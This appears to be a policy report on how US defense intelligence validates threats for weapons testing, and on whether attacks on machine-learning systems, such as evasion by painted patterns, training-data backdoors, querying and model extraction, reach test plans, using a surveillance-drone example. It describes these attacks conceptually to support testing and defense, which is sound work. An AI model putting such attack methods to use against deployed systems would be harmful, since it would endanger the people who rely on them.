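# Intelligence Validation of Test Threats and the Portrayal of Attacks on Military AI

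## Who tests military systems, who assesses the enemy, and what an attack on AI is

Intelligence validation of test threats is a step in how the United States buys weapons and information systems. Before testers attack a new system with an imitation of an enemy missile, jammer or hacking method, a defense intelligence organization should confirm that an enemy has that capability, or will have it while the system is in service. A capability that has passed this check is called a validated threat. The check suits missiles and radars, which enemies build in factories, display in parades and sell abroad, so analysts can usually find some trace of them. It is less suited to attacks on machine-learning models, because a method of fooling a model may consist of a computer file and some paint, and may never become known outside the enemy unit that has it.

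The buyer is the US Department of Defense (DoD), which now also calls itself the Department of War (DoW). The new name appears in its February 2026 manual on cyber testing (DoW, 2026), while the old one appears in the main rules on operational testing, from December 2024.

### Who does what

The program office buys the system. Its head, the program manager, is responsible for cost, schedule and performance. Under Instruction 5000.98, the general rulebook on operational and live fire testing from DoD (2024), the manager also budgets for the tests, convenes the team that plans them, and makes sure that stand-ins for enemy weapons are ready in time. The office therefore has considerable influence over tests it wants the system to pass, though other people judge the results.

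Each military department has an operational test agency that tests its systems and reports to the top officer of the service, not to the program office. The Navy's is the Operational Test and Evaluation Force (OPTEVFOR). According to its *Cyber Survivability Test and Evaluation Handbook* (2025), OPTEVFOR's cyber work aims to find out whether a system can survive and keep operating after exposure to cyber threats. Employees of the contractor that builds a system may take part in its operational test only in the jobs they would do in the field.

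The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational test office) oversees the agencies. The Director keeps an oversight list of the most expensive programs, those that Congress or the department watches closely, and those that provide a critical capability in war. No operational test of a listed program may start until the Director approves the plan. The Director then sends an independent report to the Secretary of Defense and the defense committees of Congress.

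The Defense Intelligence Agency assesses the enemy for the whole Defense Department, and the services run their own intelligence centers, such as the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which studies foreign ground weapons. DAU's *Operational Testing*, a reference page from the Defense Acquisition University, quotes a 2020 rule requiring programs under oversight to submit a threat report that the Defense Intelligence Agency or another part of the department has validated. This is now the Validated Online Lifecycle Threat (VOLT) report, a threat assessment for one acquisition program. Under the 2024 instruction, an intelligence representative also sits on the team that plans the tests.

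The red team has permission to attack the system and acts as an adversary would. In Manual 5000.99, on survivability, DoD (2024) requires a cyber red team in operational tests. The National Security Agency must certify any red team that works on the department's own networks.

Under this arrangement, a good red team knows which attacks would work, while intelligence analysts know, or try to find out, which attacks the enemy can carry out. The two sets of attacks are probably similar for anti-tank missiles, since a working missile is expensive and somebody has to build it. They may differ widely for machine learning, because academic researchers regularly publish working attacks, and publication doesn't show who intends to use them.

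### The kinds of test

Developmental testing happens while engineers are still building the system. The contractor and the government check whether it meets its technical requirements and look for faults that are still cheap to fix. The DoW guidance on cyber developmental testing has planners examine current threat assessments from the start. DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a problem peculiar to AI, that nobody knows how a "black box" component will perform in an untested scenario. The choice of scenarios therefore matters more for a machine-learning system than for one whose logic engineers can read in the code.

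Live fire testing means attacking a system, configured for combat, with the weapons it is likely to face or approved stand-ins for them. Traditionally, these tests used munitions and focused on how many of the crew would be hurt. The 2024 instruction also counts cyberattack, high-power microwaves, lasers, and chemical and nuclear effects as live fire, which is why the department's manual on testing AI, somewhat oddly, covers attacks on AI under live fire.

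In operational testing, ordinary military users operate the finished system, or something very close to it, under realistic combat conditions before the department buys it in quantity or fields it. In the cyber part, testers first work with the system's owner and try to defeat the system's protections under agreed conditions. In the adversarial assessment that follows, a red team plays the enemy and tries to disrupt a unit during its mission.

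The running example is a small surveillance drone with a camera and an onboard machine-learning model. The model, trained on a large set of labeled aerial photographs, draws a box around each vehicle in the video and labels it as a tank, truck, or civilian car. An operator on the ground uses the boxes to decide where to look more closely. In developmental testing, engineers measure how many vehicles the model finds and how often it labels them correctly. In live fire testing, a team shoots at the airframe and tries to break into the radio link. In operational testing, an infantry company flies the drone over a training range while another company plays the enemy and tries to move its trucks without being detected.

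### Attacks on AI

An attack on AI is a deliberate act that makes a machine-learning system fail or leak information. Not every cyberattack on a system that contains AI qualifies. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the March 2025 edition of the taxonomy from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers only attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, and leaves break-ins to the surrounding computers to ordinary cybersecurity. For example, an enemy who gets a drone's model to overlook a truck without breaking into any computer has attacked the AI, while an intruder who gets into the drone's ground station and switches the model off has carried out a cyberattack.

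Manual 5000.101, the AI testing manual from DoD (2024), names four types of attack: evasion, data poisoning, interrogation and extraction. It also mentions "counter-AI techniques", which its glossary does not define. Its definitions of the four attacks are short, and some match the security literature poorly.

Evasion means altering what a working model receives so that it gives a wrong answer. For example, an enemy might paint a pattern on a truck's roof so that a drone's model draws no box around the truck or labels it a civilian car, though a person watching the same video still sees a truck. Vassilev and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers fooled a road sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on signs. The drone's model is an object detector, which must find objects in a scene as well as name them. Detectors are harder to fool than classifiers because the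 pattern must work in many candidate boxes of different sizes. It must also keep working as distance, angle and light change. Researchers have managed this with physical objects too.

DoD's definition of evasion is much wider. It covers any "deliberate attempt to manipulate or deceive AI systems" that makes them produce inaccurate results, which would include data poisoning. It arguably also includes a camouflage net, if the crew hung the net with the model in mind. Attackers have used similarly simple methods against commercial AI. Vassilev and colleagues report a study of 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The study found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking and blurring images rather than with the mathematical methods that fill the research literature. If enemies of the drone behave the same way, the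 evidence of an attack on its AI may be something as simple as mud on a roof.

Data poisoning happens earlier, while the developers are assembling the training data. Suppose the contractor buys labeled photographs from several suppliers, and someone at one supplier adds a few hundred pictures of trucks with a small orange square on the roof, all labeled "civilian car". The model learns to associate the square with civilian cars. A year later the enemy paints orange squares on its trucks, and the model takes them for civilian cars. Security researchers call this a backdoor, and it was first demonstrated in 2017 with small patches added to training images. Other poisoning attacks reduce a model's overall accuracy, so developers can usually catch them. A backdoor is harder to detect because the drone's model can score as well as an unpoisoned one as long as no test photograph contains an orange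 square.

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues confines poisoning to the training stage. DoD also counts tampering with the data that developers use to tune a model and the data that testers use to score it. An enemy who corrupts the scoring data does not affect the drone in flight, but could make a bad model score well. The two sources also use the word "testing" differently. In the NIST taxonomy, "testing data" can mean whatever a deployed model receives, which an attacker must control to carry out an evasion attack. In the DoD manual, the test dataset is a collection of examples for evaluation.

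Interrogation means querying a model to learn from its answers. For example, the enemy might recover a crashed drone that still works, hold photographs of its own vehicles in front of the camera, and record which ones get a box. Read literally, DoD's definition (querying an AI system to obtain "information, insights, or responses") also covers the drone operator's normal use of the system. The NIST taxonomy has no entry for interrogation. The nearest term is query access, which Vassilev and colleagues treat as a capability that an attacker can use for several purposes, including evasion. They report that recent evasion methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That figure comes from experiments in which the attacker can give the model any image directly, which is easier than working through a drone's camera, but it suggests that one captured drone could help the enemy considerably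 in developing an evasion attack.

The sources differ most over the term "extraction." The NIST taxonomy defines model extraction as an attack that obtains details of a model's architecture or its parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behavior. A related attack, training data extraction, recovers the examples a generative model learned from. In the drone example, the enemy might show the captured model many thousands of photographs, record every label, and train a close copy on the results. Engineers could then take their time developing a paint pattern against the copy, since a pattern that fools one model will sometimes fool another trained for the same task.

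DoD defines extraction as "retrieving specific information or features from data using AI techniques". This describes a drone picking a truck out of a video frame, which involves no attack. Only the security meaning fits the manual's list, which also includes poisoning, interrogation and evasion, so the term presumably refers to an attack on AI. But a tester who checks the glossary to find out what to test will find a description of ordinary image analysis.

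### AI-based threats are a different matter

DoD Instruction 5000.98 and the survivability manual both list "AI-based threats" among the dangers that tests should include where relevant. The phrase most naturally means an adversary's use of AI as a weapon or tool, though readers often take it to mean attacks on AI. Examples include an enemy interceptor that finds the drone with its own vision model, and malicious code that was written with the help of a language model and infects the ground station.

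An AI-based threat and an attack on AI can be entirely separate. An AI-based threat can strike a system that contains no AI, such as a fuel truck, and an attack on AI may require only paint. They can also coincide, as when an enemy uses its own model to design the pattern for the truck's roof. A test plan can satisfy the line about AI-based threats without testing the drone's model. Such a test would show whether the operator can evade the interceptor, but not whether a painted truck gets past the camera.

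The general instruction cites the AI manual as 5000.97, but the department published it as 5000.101.

### The question for testers

The survivability manual tells operational testers to represent the enemy's "most likely and most dangerous validated courses of action". Without validation, a test team could fail a good system by inventing an enemy who does not exist, and a program office could pass a bad one by choosing an enemy who is easy to beat. A shared, independently approved picture of the enemy protects against both and gives the two sides something to refer to when they argue about a bad result.

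Suppose the red team wants to paint the roofs of the opposing company's trucks, and the program manager asks which enemy does this. If the intelligence organization has no report of anyone doing it, the manager can say that the attack is not a validated threat and does not belong in the test. If a test may portray only validated threats, and little is documented about enemy attacks on AI, are those attacks missing from the tests?

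Both conditions need checking. The rule may be looser in practice than the word "validated" implies, and classified reporting may contain much that the public record does not. If both conditions hold, the drone could pass its adversarial assessment, and the operational test office could truthfully report that it did, even though no one had tried the cheapest attack on the part of the drone that makes it worth buying.

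## How defense intelligence validates a threat

The strength of the program manager's objection to the painted roof, that nobody has validated the threat, depends on how threats are validated. The Department of Defense's *Intelligence Support to the Adaptive Acquisition Framework (ISTAAF) Guidebook* (2021) gives the fullest public description of the procedure, as optional advice for program managers and the intelligence analysts who support them. *DoD Instruction 5000.86 Acquisition Intelligence* (2020) sets the binding rules. The Defense Intelligence Agency also has its own instruction on validation, but keeps it on a classified network, so outsiders know it only through documents that cite it.

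### From the request to the report

The process starts with an acquisition intelligence analyst, who works in or alongside the program office and deals with the intelligence agencies on its behalf. The analyst writes a formal request, called a production requirement, and enters it in COLISEUM, an online system that routes each request to the intelligence center responsible for the subject. The answer depends heavily on how the request is worded. In *Defense Intelligence* (2016), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), officials from a Pentagon office that studies why programs overrun their budgets complained that these requests were often vague or inaccurate. If the drone's analyst asks about threats to a small unmanned aircraft and doesn't mention that a machine-learning model picks out the vehicles, the answer will probably cover jammers and guns but not attacks on the model.

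A Threat Steering Group then meets. Under the Department of Defense guidebook, its members come from the program office, the testing community, and the Defense Intelligence Agency or a service intelligence center, along with the program's own analyst. Under the Space Force (2026) instruction on acquisition intelligence, the group includes someone from the operational test office if the program is on the oversight list. The group identifies the system's key performance parameters (the few requirements it must meet to be worth having), its critical components, and the threats that bear on them. For the drone, one parameter might be the share of vehicles that the model finds from a given height, which would make the model a critical component. Because the group includes testers, one who knows the research on attacks could bring up paint at this early stage.

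The group also chooses threat modules. A module is a standing assessment of one kind of threat, such as fighter aircraft, and the Defense Intelligence Agency keeps the modules in an online library on classified networks. The Space Force requires its own intelligence center to project the threat in each module twenty years ahead and to update the module at least every two years. A finished module is the position of the whole defense intelligence community on its topic, so people writing a threat report don't have to debate again how far a particular missile flies.

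A service intelligence center then writes the VOLT report. Much of the text comes from the modules, and the new part explains why each module matters to this program. For the drone, analysts might use a module on jamming to work out the distance at which a known jammer would cut the radio link. If no module covers attacks on machine learning, they have to write that part from scratch or leave it out.

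### Critical intelligence parameters

The report also contains critical intelligence parameters, which are thresholds in an enemy capability beyond which the US system may no longer be able to do its job. In its instruction on acquisition intelligence, the Department of the Air Force (2025) wants analysts to build them around specific quantities and technical characteristics, such as radar cross-section, armor thickness and acoustic characteristics. For example, if a new anti-tank missile can penetrate 800 millimeters of armor, the program would set a parameter at 800 millimeters, and an intelligence center would watch for enemy tanks with thicker armor.

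The parameter is "breached" when an enemy crosses the threshold. Instruction 5000.86 then requires the program manager to convene a Configuration Steering Board, which considers changes to the system. The Department of Defense would rather programs anticipate the breach and pay for an upgrade beforehand, which requires someone to keep monitoring the parameters. The Department of the Air Force tells its intelligence centers to monitor them continuously, if resources allow.

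Such a parameter is harder to write for an attack on AI. An analyst can estimate the thickness of a tank's armor without knowing anything about American missiles, but how well a paint pattern works depends on the drone's model as much as on the paint, and may change every time the contractor retrains the model. A parameter about access would probably work better. For example, the program could ask the intelligence center to report if an enemy recovers an intact drone or steals a copy of the model, since either would make a good pattern much easier to develop. Intelligence agencies have plenty of practice looking for events like these.

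### Who validates, and who can waive the report

Validation is the last step, and the size of the program determines who does it. The top cost category covers programs that expect to spend more than $525 million on research, development and testing, or more than $3.065 billion on procurement, in 2020 dollars, according to the Department of the Air Force. Within that category, the Defense Intelligence Agency validates the VOLT reports of programs for which the Pentagon's acquisition chief makes the major decisions, and of equivalent information systems. The military department or agency that owns the program validates all other reports, according to AcqNotes' *Validated Online Lifecycle Threat (VOLT) Report*, an unofficial summary last updated in July 2021.

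An Army intelligence center would therefore probably write the drone's report, and the Army would validate it. The validators would be independent of the program office but would belong to the service that wants the drone.

The sources differ somewhat on which programs need a report. According to AcqNotes, every program in the three main cost categories needs one unless the official who approves its move from one phase to the next grants a waiver. For a program on the oversight list, the operational test office must also agree to the waiver. The Department of Defense guidebook requires a report for every program on the oversight list and for major capability acquisitions, the ordinary route for large weapons. Programs on faster routes, such as urgent purchases, can ask for a report if the intelligence agencies can produce one.

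The Army might well buy a small drone by a faster route, and the drone might not be on the oversight list. There may then be no VOLT report, and the manager's objection would be too broad, because it would also exclude the jammers and rifles. The Defense Intelligence Agency may have general modules on both, but nobody would have formally assessed them as threats to this drone either, and no manager would conclude that the test should leave out jamming.

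### Intent, capability and opportunity

The Department of Defense guidebook defines a threat as an adversary's "intent, capability and opportunity to target, exploit or compromise" critical US technologies, programs or information. For the painted roof, intent is easy to establish, because any army that moves trucks near a hostile drone would want it to miss them. Opportunity depends mostly on the American system and how soldiers use it. The drone flies over roads, so the enemy can show it whatever they like. They have much less opportunity to poison the training data, which would require access to the contractor or one of its suppliers.

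That leaves capability, which is where the manager and the red team really disagree. For a paint pattern, capability may mean a few engineers, some computing power and a similar model to practice on. Many armies have all of these, so an analyst could argue that capability is nearly universal. Another analyst could reply that a pattern that works in a laboratory is far from one that works on a muddy truck at the right moment, and that nobody has shown this enemy can manage it. The definition doesn't specify how close the enemy must be to a pattern that works in the field.

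Other official definitions are looser. The glossary of the Department of Defense's Instruction 5000.86 leaves out opportunity and mentions only "intention and capability". It then describes a threat as the sum of an adversary's "potential strengths, capabilities, and strategic objectives" that could reduce a system's effectiveness. The Space Force uses almost the same wording, without the part about intention, and takes it from the Defense Intelligence Agency's 2018 instruction. None of the definitions requires that anyone has seen the enemy use the capability, so the manager who asks which enemy does this is setting a higher bar than they do.

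The time horizon further lowers the standard a threat must meet. Instruction 5000.86 requires program offices to focus on the emerging or projected threat, looking at least ten years past initial operational capability, when the first units can use the system. The Department of Defense repeats this requirement separately for developmental and operational testing. If the first infantry companies get the drone in 2028, testers should consider the enemy of 2038. A proper report will therefore include some threats that no enemy has yet. The Department of the Air Force acknowledges this and asks analysts to be especially clear about how they reached their assessments when they forecast threats that do not exist.

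Analysts can forecast a missile threat by extrapolating from an engine test or an older version of the same weapon. To forecast attacks on AI, they would have to rely more on published research and a country's general technical competence, because public evidence on particular adversaries is scarce. No specific paint pattern will stay effective for ten years, since the contractor will retrain the drone's model many times by then. A ten-year forecast could sensibly describe at most a kind of attack and how much effort an enemy could put into it.

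### What validation certifies

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets the standards for these judgments in Intelligence Community Directive 203, and the Department of the Air Force applies them to all its acquisition intelligence analysts. Under the directive, analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources and separate what the sources reported from their own assumptions and conclusions. A companion directive, number 206, covers how they cite sources. Analysts who think an assessment is biased can go to their superiors or to an ombudsman.

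Directive 203 also distinguishes how likely an event is from how confident analysts are in their judgment, which people often mix up. Analysts express likelihood on a fixed scale, where "unlikely" means a 20 to 45 percent chance, "likely" 55 to 80 percent, and "almost certain" 95 to 99 percent. Their confidence depends on how much evidence they have, how good it is, and how well they understand the subject. The directive tells them not to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence.

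For example, analysts might judge it likely that a certain army will be able to hide vehicles from American detection models by 2038. They might have low confidence in that judgment because they have many research papers from that country but no reports from inside its army. As far as I can tell from the standards alone, that assessment would be acceptable and the responsible center could validate it, though a busy center might not want to.

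Validation therefore certifies that the organization responsible for the subject has checked the assessment, stands behind it, and authorizes its use in buying and testing. It does not certify that the enemy will use the capability, or that the capability would work against this particular system. The test is meant to find out the latter. Validation also does not cover whether the equipment or team standing in for the enemy realistically represents the enemy, which testers have to establish separately.

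It also doesn't certify that the list is complete. An attack may be missing because analysts concluded that no enemy could carry it out, because no one asked about it, or because the request is still waiting in a queue. A program manager who says that an attack "is not a validated threat" could mean any of these, and only the first is evidence that the drone is safe from it.

### When there is no validated report

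When a program has no timely formal reporting, the Department of Defense guidebook lets the program's analyst write "tailored, non-validated, threat products" for the program office. The analyst can combine open sources and raw reporting with finished intelligence that the agencies have already validated. According to the guidebook, such a product is often better than no threat intelligence at all. Programs that must have a VOLT report should still request one.

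The best-developed example is the Adversary Cyber Threat Assessment, an Air Force product in which the program's own analyst describes the cyber threats to one system. It doesn't count as finished intelligence, but the Department of Defense guidebook lists test planning among its uses and notes that many managers accept one while they wait for an intelligence center to finish its own. The drone's analyst could write something similar about the detection model in a few weeks, using published experiments on fooling detectors and whatever the agencies know about the enemy's engineers.

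Terms vary between the services. In the Space Force, a "tailored threat assessment" is a validated product that the service's intelligence center writes with the program's analyst. Space Force programs can also use a computer model of a threat that has not been validated, but analysts must request a waiver first.

A tailored product has limits in an operational test because Instruction 5000.86 requires threat representations, the stand-ins for the enemy, to be both validated and accredited so that they portray threat systems accurately. The instruction makes no exception for threats that only a program's analyst has described. A tailored product can get the painted roof into the planning discussion, but the manager can still cite this requirement to object when the red team wants to paint the roof. The analyst can also ask for more intelligence. When published reporting doesn't cover a program's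 needs, the Department of the Air Force has analysts request new assessments and, if necessary, new collection, and note the requests in the program's documents, which at least leaves a record of the gap.

### Reasons for the rule

Validation keeps the program office from understating the threat and the red team from overstating it. It also keeps the final decision from resting with the program's own analyst, who is not fully independent because analysts in the Department of the Air Force take program direction from the program manager. In the Space Force, the intelligence chief settles disputes over how to interpret finished threat intelligence, and the number and position of enemy forces in simulations must follow defense intelligence assessments.

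The rule also makes results comparable. If two companies offer competing drones and one faces a stronger jammer, the scores don't show which drone is better. The same problem arises if the Army tests one drone in two different years against different jammers. The Space Force instruction cites a 2023 guidance document called *One Red, Bring Your Own Blue*, whose title sums up the idea that every program brings its own system and they all face the same enemy.

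Finally, a shared threat assessment connects the test to what the department asked for. Under Instruction 5000.86, the Department of Defense has program offices compare the threat with the system's requirements and turn those requirements into engineering specifications that exceed the threat's capabilities. If the Army ordered a drone that could withstand a certain jammer and then tested it against one ten times as strong, a failure would not be evidence that the contractor had delivered a bad drone or that any jammer an enemy owns would endanger soldiers. Changing the drone to pass the test could be expensive and make it too heavy.

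These are good reasons, and they also apply to attacks on AI. A red team with the model's full source code and unlimited queries can almost always find an image that fools it, but such a test may have little to do with what an enemy could do by painting a truck. But because the requirements, the specifications and the test all rest on one assessment, anything the assessment omits is likely to be missing from all of them. If it omits painted vehicles, the contractor has no requirement to handle them, so nobody designs for them, and the test includes no validated threat that would expose the omission. A short official list of threats also lets a manager who wants a beatable enemy have one without inventing it.

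### Slow reports, and the change to VOLT

The VOLT report is an attempt to fix a slow system. Until the late 2010s, programs relied on the System Threat Assessment Report, a separate document for each program. Officials told GAO that these reports were often several hundred pages long, took up to nine months to produce, and tended to arrive after the department had approved the requirements and engineers were well into the design. They said program managers used the reports mainly to meet a documentation requirement before a decision meeting. The Defense Intelligence Agency had found that as much as 80 percent of the content was repetitive and not specific to any program.

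The agency decided to write the repetitive part once, as modules, and assemble each program's report from them. In a 2015 pilot, it produced a VOLT report in three months for the planned replacement of an Air Force radar aircraft. It expected to spend nearly $2.5 million on the modular system by the end of fiscal year 2016 and to finish it a year later. Modules also replaced an older series of assessments, one for each area of warfare. Like those assessments, they looked twenty years ahead and had to be updated every two years.

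Army officials told GAO that fixed modules might give them less detail about their own programs than the old reports had, and Air Force officials on the radar aircraft program said that the agency was building the system without input from program offices. GAO recommended that the agency plan how to explain the system to its users and collect their feedback. It also recommended department-wide certification for people who provide intelligence to programs. At the time, the Air Force required specific training for this work, the Army offered optional training, and the Navy had no formal department-wide training. The Department of Defense agreed with all four of GAO's recommendations.

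The nine-month and 80 percent figures are officials' own estimates, the three-month figure comes from a single pilot, and the six programs that GAO examined closely were not a representative sample. Still, the account is plausible, and it implies a problem for new kinds of threat. Modules save time because analysts can reuse them, so the first program that needs an assessment of attacks on detection models gets no such saving. It also has to compete for analysts with programs that need updates on missiles.

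That competition has continued. In 2021 the Department of Defense guidebook described the defense intelligence agencies as "task-saturated," with demand for intelligence exceeding their capacity to produce it. It encouraged program offices to submit formal requests even for work the agencies could not take on, so that the agencies could use them to argue for more resources. In 2026 the Space Force was still setting up a program to plan, prioritize and fund its intelligence center's production, with full funding due only in fiscal year 2027. Neither source gives the current waiting time for a VOLT report, so it is hard to tell how much of the pilot's improvement lasted.

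### What survives the reforms of 2025 and 2026

In a memo of August 20, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, abolished the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform*. The Joint Staff had used JCIDS to identify gaps in military capabilities and validate requirements for new systems. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council, which consists of the services' vice chiefs and is chaired by the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, was to stop validating the services' own requirement documents. Former officials mostly welcomed the change. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, said the process had added a lot of bureaucracy and little value. A senior service official was less sure and called the lost step important for rigor.

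The council validated requirements, meaning what a system should be able to do, while intelligence organizations validate threats, meaning what an enemy can do. Threat validation can continue without requirements validation, but the two were connected. Under JCIDS, as the Department of the Air Force described the process in early 2025, the Defense Intelligence Agency checked the threat sections of the most important requirement documents. Without JCIDS, that check needed to become part of another process.

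The rules on threats themselves seem to still be in force. DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log* records that the Joint Forces Requirement Process replaced JCIDS on January 15, 2026, and that the department issued a second change to Instruction 5000.02, its general rules for the routes by which it buys systems, on April 8. The log gives only titles and dates, so it doesn't show whether either document changes how programs get their threat assessments. The newest version of Instruction 5000.86 it lists is from September 2020, and that version contains the ten-year horizon and the requirement for validated threat representations. Section 4211 of Title 10 also requires programs to take intelligence into account in their acquisition strategies. A memo can't repeal that law, but the law covers strategies, not what a red team may do in a test.

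The Space Force's February 2026 instruction gives the clearest view of the new arrangement. It still cites Instruction 5000.86 and uses VOLT reports, threat modules and critical intelligence parameters, and the Defense Intelligence Agency still validates the assessments of the largest programs. Programs that were already in JCIDS may continue under the old rules if they meet certain conditions. For the rest, the Space Force's intelligence staff now certifies the threat content of the service's requirements, and a Joint Staff office certifies it for requirements that the joint council still manages.

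On April 16 the Space Force replaced the certification procedure again. Its intelligence staff now certifies each program when the service validates a broad requirement for a mission area, to confirm that threat intelligence informed the requirement, and again before the service certifies the acquisition strategy. The new text drops February's checklist, which named a cyber assessment covering the system's whole life and a supply chain risk assessment. It replaces the checklist with a more open-ended request that sponsors reduce technological surprise by identifying emerging and disruptive technologies that "if fielded, would significantly degrade the requirement".

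That request suits attacks on AI better than anything in the older procedure, since it starts from what would hurt the system, whether or not an enemy already has it. A sponsor of a satellite with an onboard detection model could list adversarial patterns under this heading without waiting for an intelligence report. However, the memorandum uses the word "should", and it expires after a year unless the Space Force writes it into the instruction first. It also applies only to the Space Force, so it wouldn't cover an Army drone.

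## How testers and red teams turn a validated threat into an attack

A validated threat is only a description. Testers need a stand-in for the enemy to attack the drone, such as a working jammer or a team that breaks in. This stand-in, or surrogate, must resemble the enemy closely enough for the test result to be meaningful. Instruction 5000.86 therefore requires a second check, also called validation, which compares the surrogate with the approved description of the enemy.

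Testers can compare a test jammer with an enemy's mostly by measurement. It is much harder to define how to compare a red team with an enemy's hackers, and over the years the rules have come to require only a rougher match.

### Comparing a surrogate with the real weapon

The best way to represent an enemy weapon in a test is to use the weapon itself. According to *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA)*, a chapter of the latest annual report from the operational test office (DOT&E), the United States acquires foreign weapons so that testers can use them against American systems or engineers can take them apart and build surrogates from what they learn. When no real weapon is available, the engineers have to work from intelligence data.

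DOT&E's older guidance, *Threat Representation*, defines validation as a set of "technical and operational comparisons" between the real threat and the planned stand-in. If the drone's threat report includes a truck-mounted jammer, the technical comparison would cover its power, frequencies and waveform. The operational comparison would cover how the enemy uses it, such as how many jammers a battalion has, how far behind the front they sit, and whether crews transmit continuously or in short bursts to avoid being located.

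Suppose intelligence estimates the real jammer's power at 20 watts, and the Army's surrogate transmits at 15 watts but otherwise matches it. In open air a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so the real jammer has the same effect at √(20/15), or about 1.15, times the distance. If the surrogate cuts the drone's link from 870 meters away, the real one would do it from about a kilometer. The intelligence estimate is also uncertain, and if the real jammer's power could be anywhere from 15 to 25 watts, the distance could be anywhere from 870 to about 1,120 meters. Testers can calculate roughly how much the difference between the surrogate and the real jammer matters and include that in their report.

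Engineers also verify the surrogate by checking that it does what its designers intended. In the last step, accreditation, an official reviews the known differences and decides whether the surrogate is good enough for one particular test. The 15-watt jammer might be fine for testing the drone's radio link but useless for testing a missile's radar, so accreditation for one test doesn't cover the other.

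Under the older guidance, each service compares surrogates with the threats they represent, while DOT&E monitors this and approves the use of every threat and surrogate through the test plan. If a surrogate falls short in a way that matters, the program's master plan should list this as a test limitation and explain how the testers will reduce its effect. The plan should also specify how many of each threat the test needs, because one jammer, even with exactly the right power, doesn't adequately represent an enemy with twelve.

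Department of Defense Manual 5000.99 involves intelligence organizations in the second check as well. The working group that plans survivability tests must ask the appropriate intelligence organization to help set the criteria for accrediting surrogates. For programs on the oversight list, final plans must reach the operational test office at least 30 days before the test or accreditation event begins.

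Under the guidance for space systems, testers should use the enemy's actual system whenever possible and an accredited surrogate if they can't. If neither is available despite efforts to build or buy one, they should use an accredited computer model. The last resort is a "white card", where an umpire announces that an attack has happened.

DOT&E paid this special attention to space because, it said, a widespread assumption that satellites would operate in a peaceful environment had limited how testers represented threats to them. The office called the assumption no longer valid and added that a lack of provision for a threat in a satellite's design "does not justify exclusion of that threat from the test environment". A program manager who objected to testing a drone against painted trucks because the Army had never ordered a drone that could cope with them would be making the argument that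 the office rejected.

There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this passage. It covers only space systems and still requires a validated threat assessment. It also comes from a collection of advice on writing master plans that was tied to an earlier guidebook, and the Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024) cancelled the memorandum that had issued that guidebook. The passage shows how the office has reasoned about missing threats, but it is probably not an enforceable rule today.

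### The Threat Resource Activity

Few test agencies could do these comparisons alone, because intelligence agencies hold the details of the enemy's equipment and the services own the test ranges. The Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA) connects the intelligence agencies with the services. The operational test office and the Defense Intelligence Agency have run it jointly since 2000, with a staff of the agency's analysts, engineers, modelers and scientists. TETRA leads the verification, validation and certification of surrogates, where it assesses the uncertainty in how each one compares with the system soldiers would meet in combat.

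DOT&E reports that TETRA supported 14 validation efforts and managed 130 intelligence analysis projects in fiscal year 2025. It finished ten models of radio-frequency threats, ten of infrared and optical threats, and more than 50 detailed models that react to what the American system does, as a real radar operator would when jammed. Test agencies plan tests against specific weapons using TETRA's database of about 3,380 threats and more than 2,000 surrogates, targets, models and pieces of foreign equipment. These totals don't show how many threats have no surrogate, since a well-known missile may have several.

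TETRA also tells the people who acquire foreign weapons what testers want. It drew up a list of the test office's top 50 priorities for fiscal year 2026, and it leads an acquisition team called Project Doctor Mafia, which supplied American ranges with several items they had never had before. DOT&E's report from the previous year describes an earlier step, in which TETRA worked out the design, armament and performance of small boats that might threaten American ships so that the Navy would know what its target boats had to be like.

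These descriptions come from the office itself and mostly report how much work it did. The chapter gives no figures for how closely the surrogates match the real weapons or how many failed the comparison. Validation methods are not fully settled even for jamming equipment, since one of the 14 efforts was to develop a way to validate the tools used with a new American jammer.

Much of TETRA's recent work concerns AI, mainly AI used by enemies. DOT&E reports that the group studied 38 projects on electronic warfare with AI, wrote 19 reports, and combined them into a compendium for testers and intelligence analysts. An AI jammer detects the signals around it and chooses its own response. Engineers can measure its power but can't list its behavior in advance, so a surrogate has to make decisions roughly as the enemy's software would. Hardware validation then starts to involve the difficulty of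 unpredictable behavior, which cyber testers have always faced.

Two items in the report come closer to attacks on AI. TETRA reviewed the threat report of one unnamed program partly to account for vulnerabilities that machine learning introduces. It also worked with the department's Center for Countermeasures on tests of an autonomous Army transport vehicle, and the center found that it could imitate an enemy using lasers to degrade the vehicle's lidar, the sensor that measures distances with light. The laser interferes with the sensor rather than fooling the software that interprets its data. A laser has a wavelength and a power, so it fits the existing procedure easily. The chapter mentions no surrogate for an attack on a machine-learning model, such as a painted pattern, but the public chapter is a summary, so one could exist.

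### The two phases of a cyber test

In August 2014 Michael Gilmore, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), issued *Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Cybersecurity in Acquisition Programs*, which required the services' test agencies to include cyber threats in the operational tests of programs under oversight "with the same rigor as other threats". It replaced an earlier six-step process with two phases. The procedures applied to any system on the oversight list that could send or receive digital information, even through a USB stick. A system with a two-way connection to an outside network had to go through both phases.

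The first is the cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment, in which testers work openly with the people who run the system. They read its documents, interview its administrators, scan it with automated tools, try to crack its passwords, and break in where they can. Under the 2014 procedures, testers record the starting point of each technique, how long it took and whether it worked. They also grade its difficulty, from low if someone without training could do it to high if it takes the training and resources of, for example, a nation state.

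For the drone, the testers might find that every ground station leaves the factory with the same maintenance password. DOT&E's *Cybersecurity OT&E* (2018), a short guide to the office's later procedures, recommends holding this first phase early enough that the program can fix what the testers find, but late enough that the findings still describe the system when the second phase starts.

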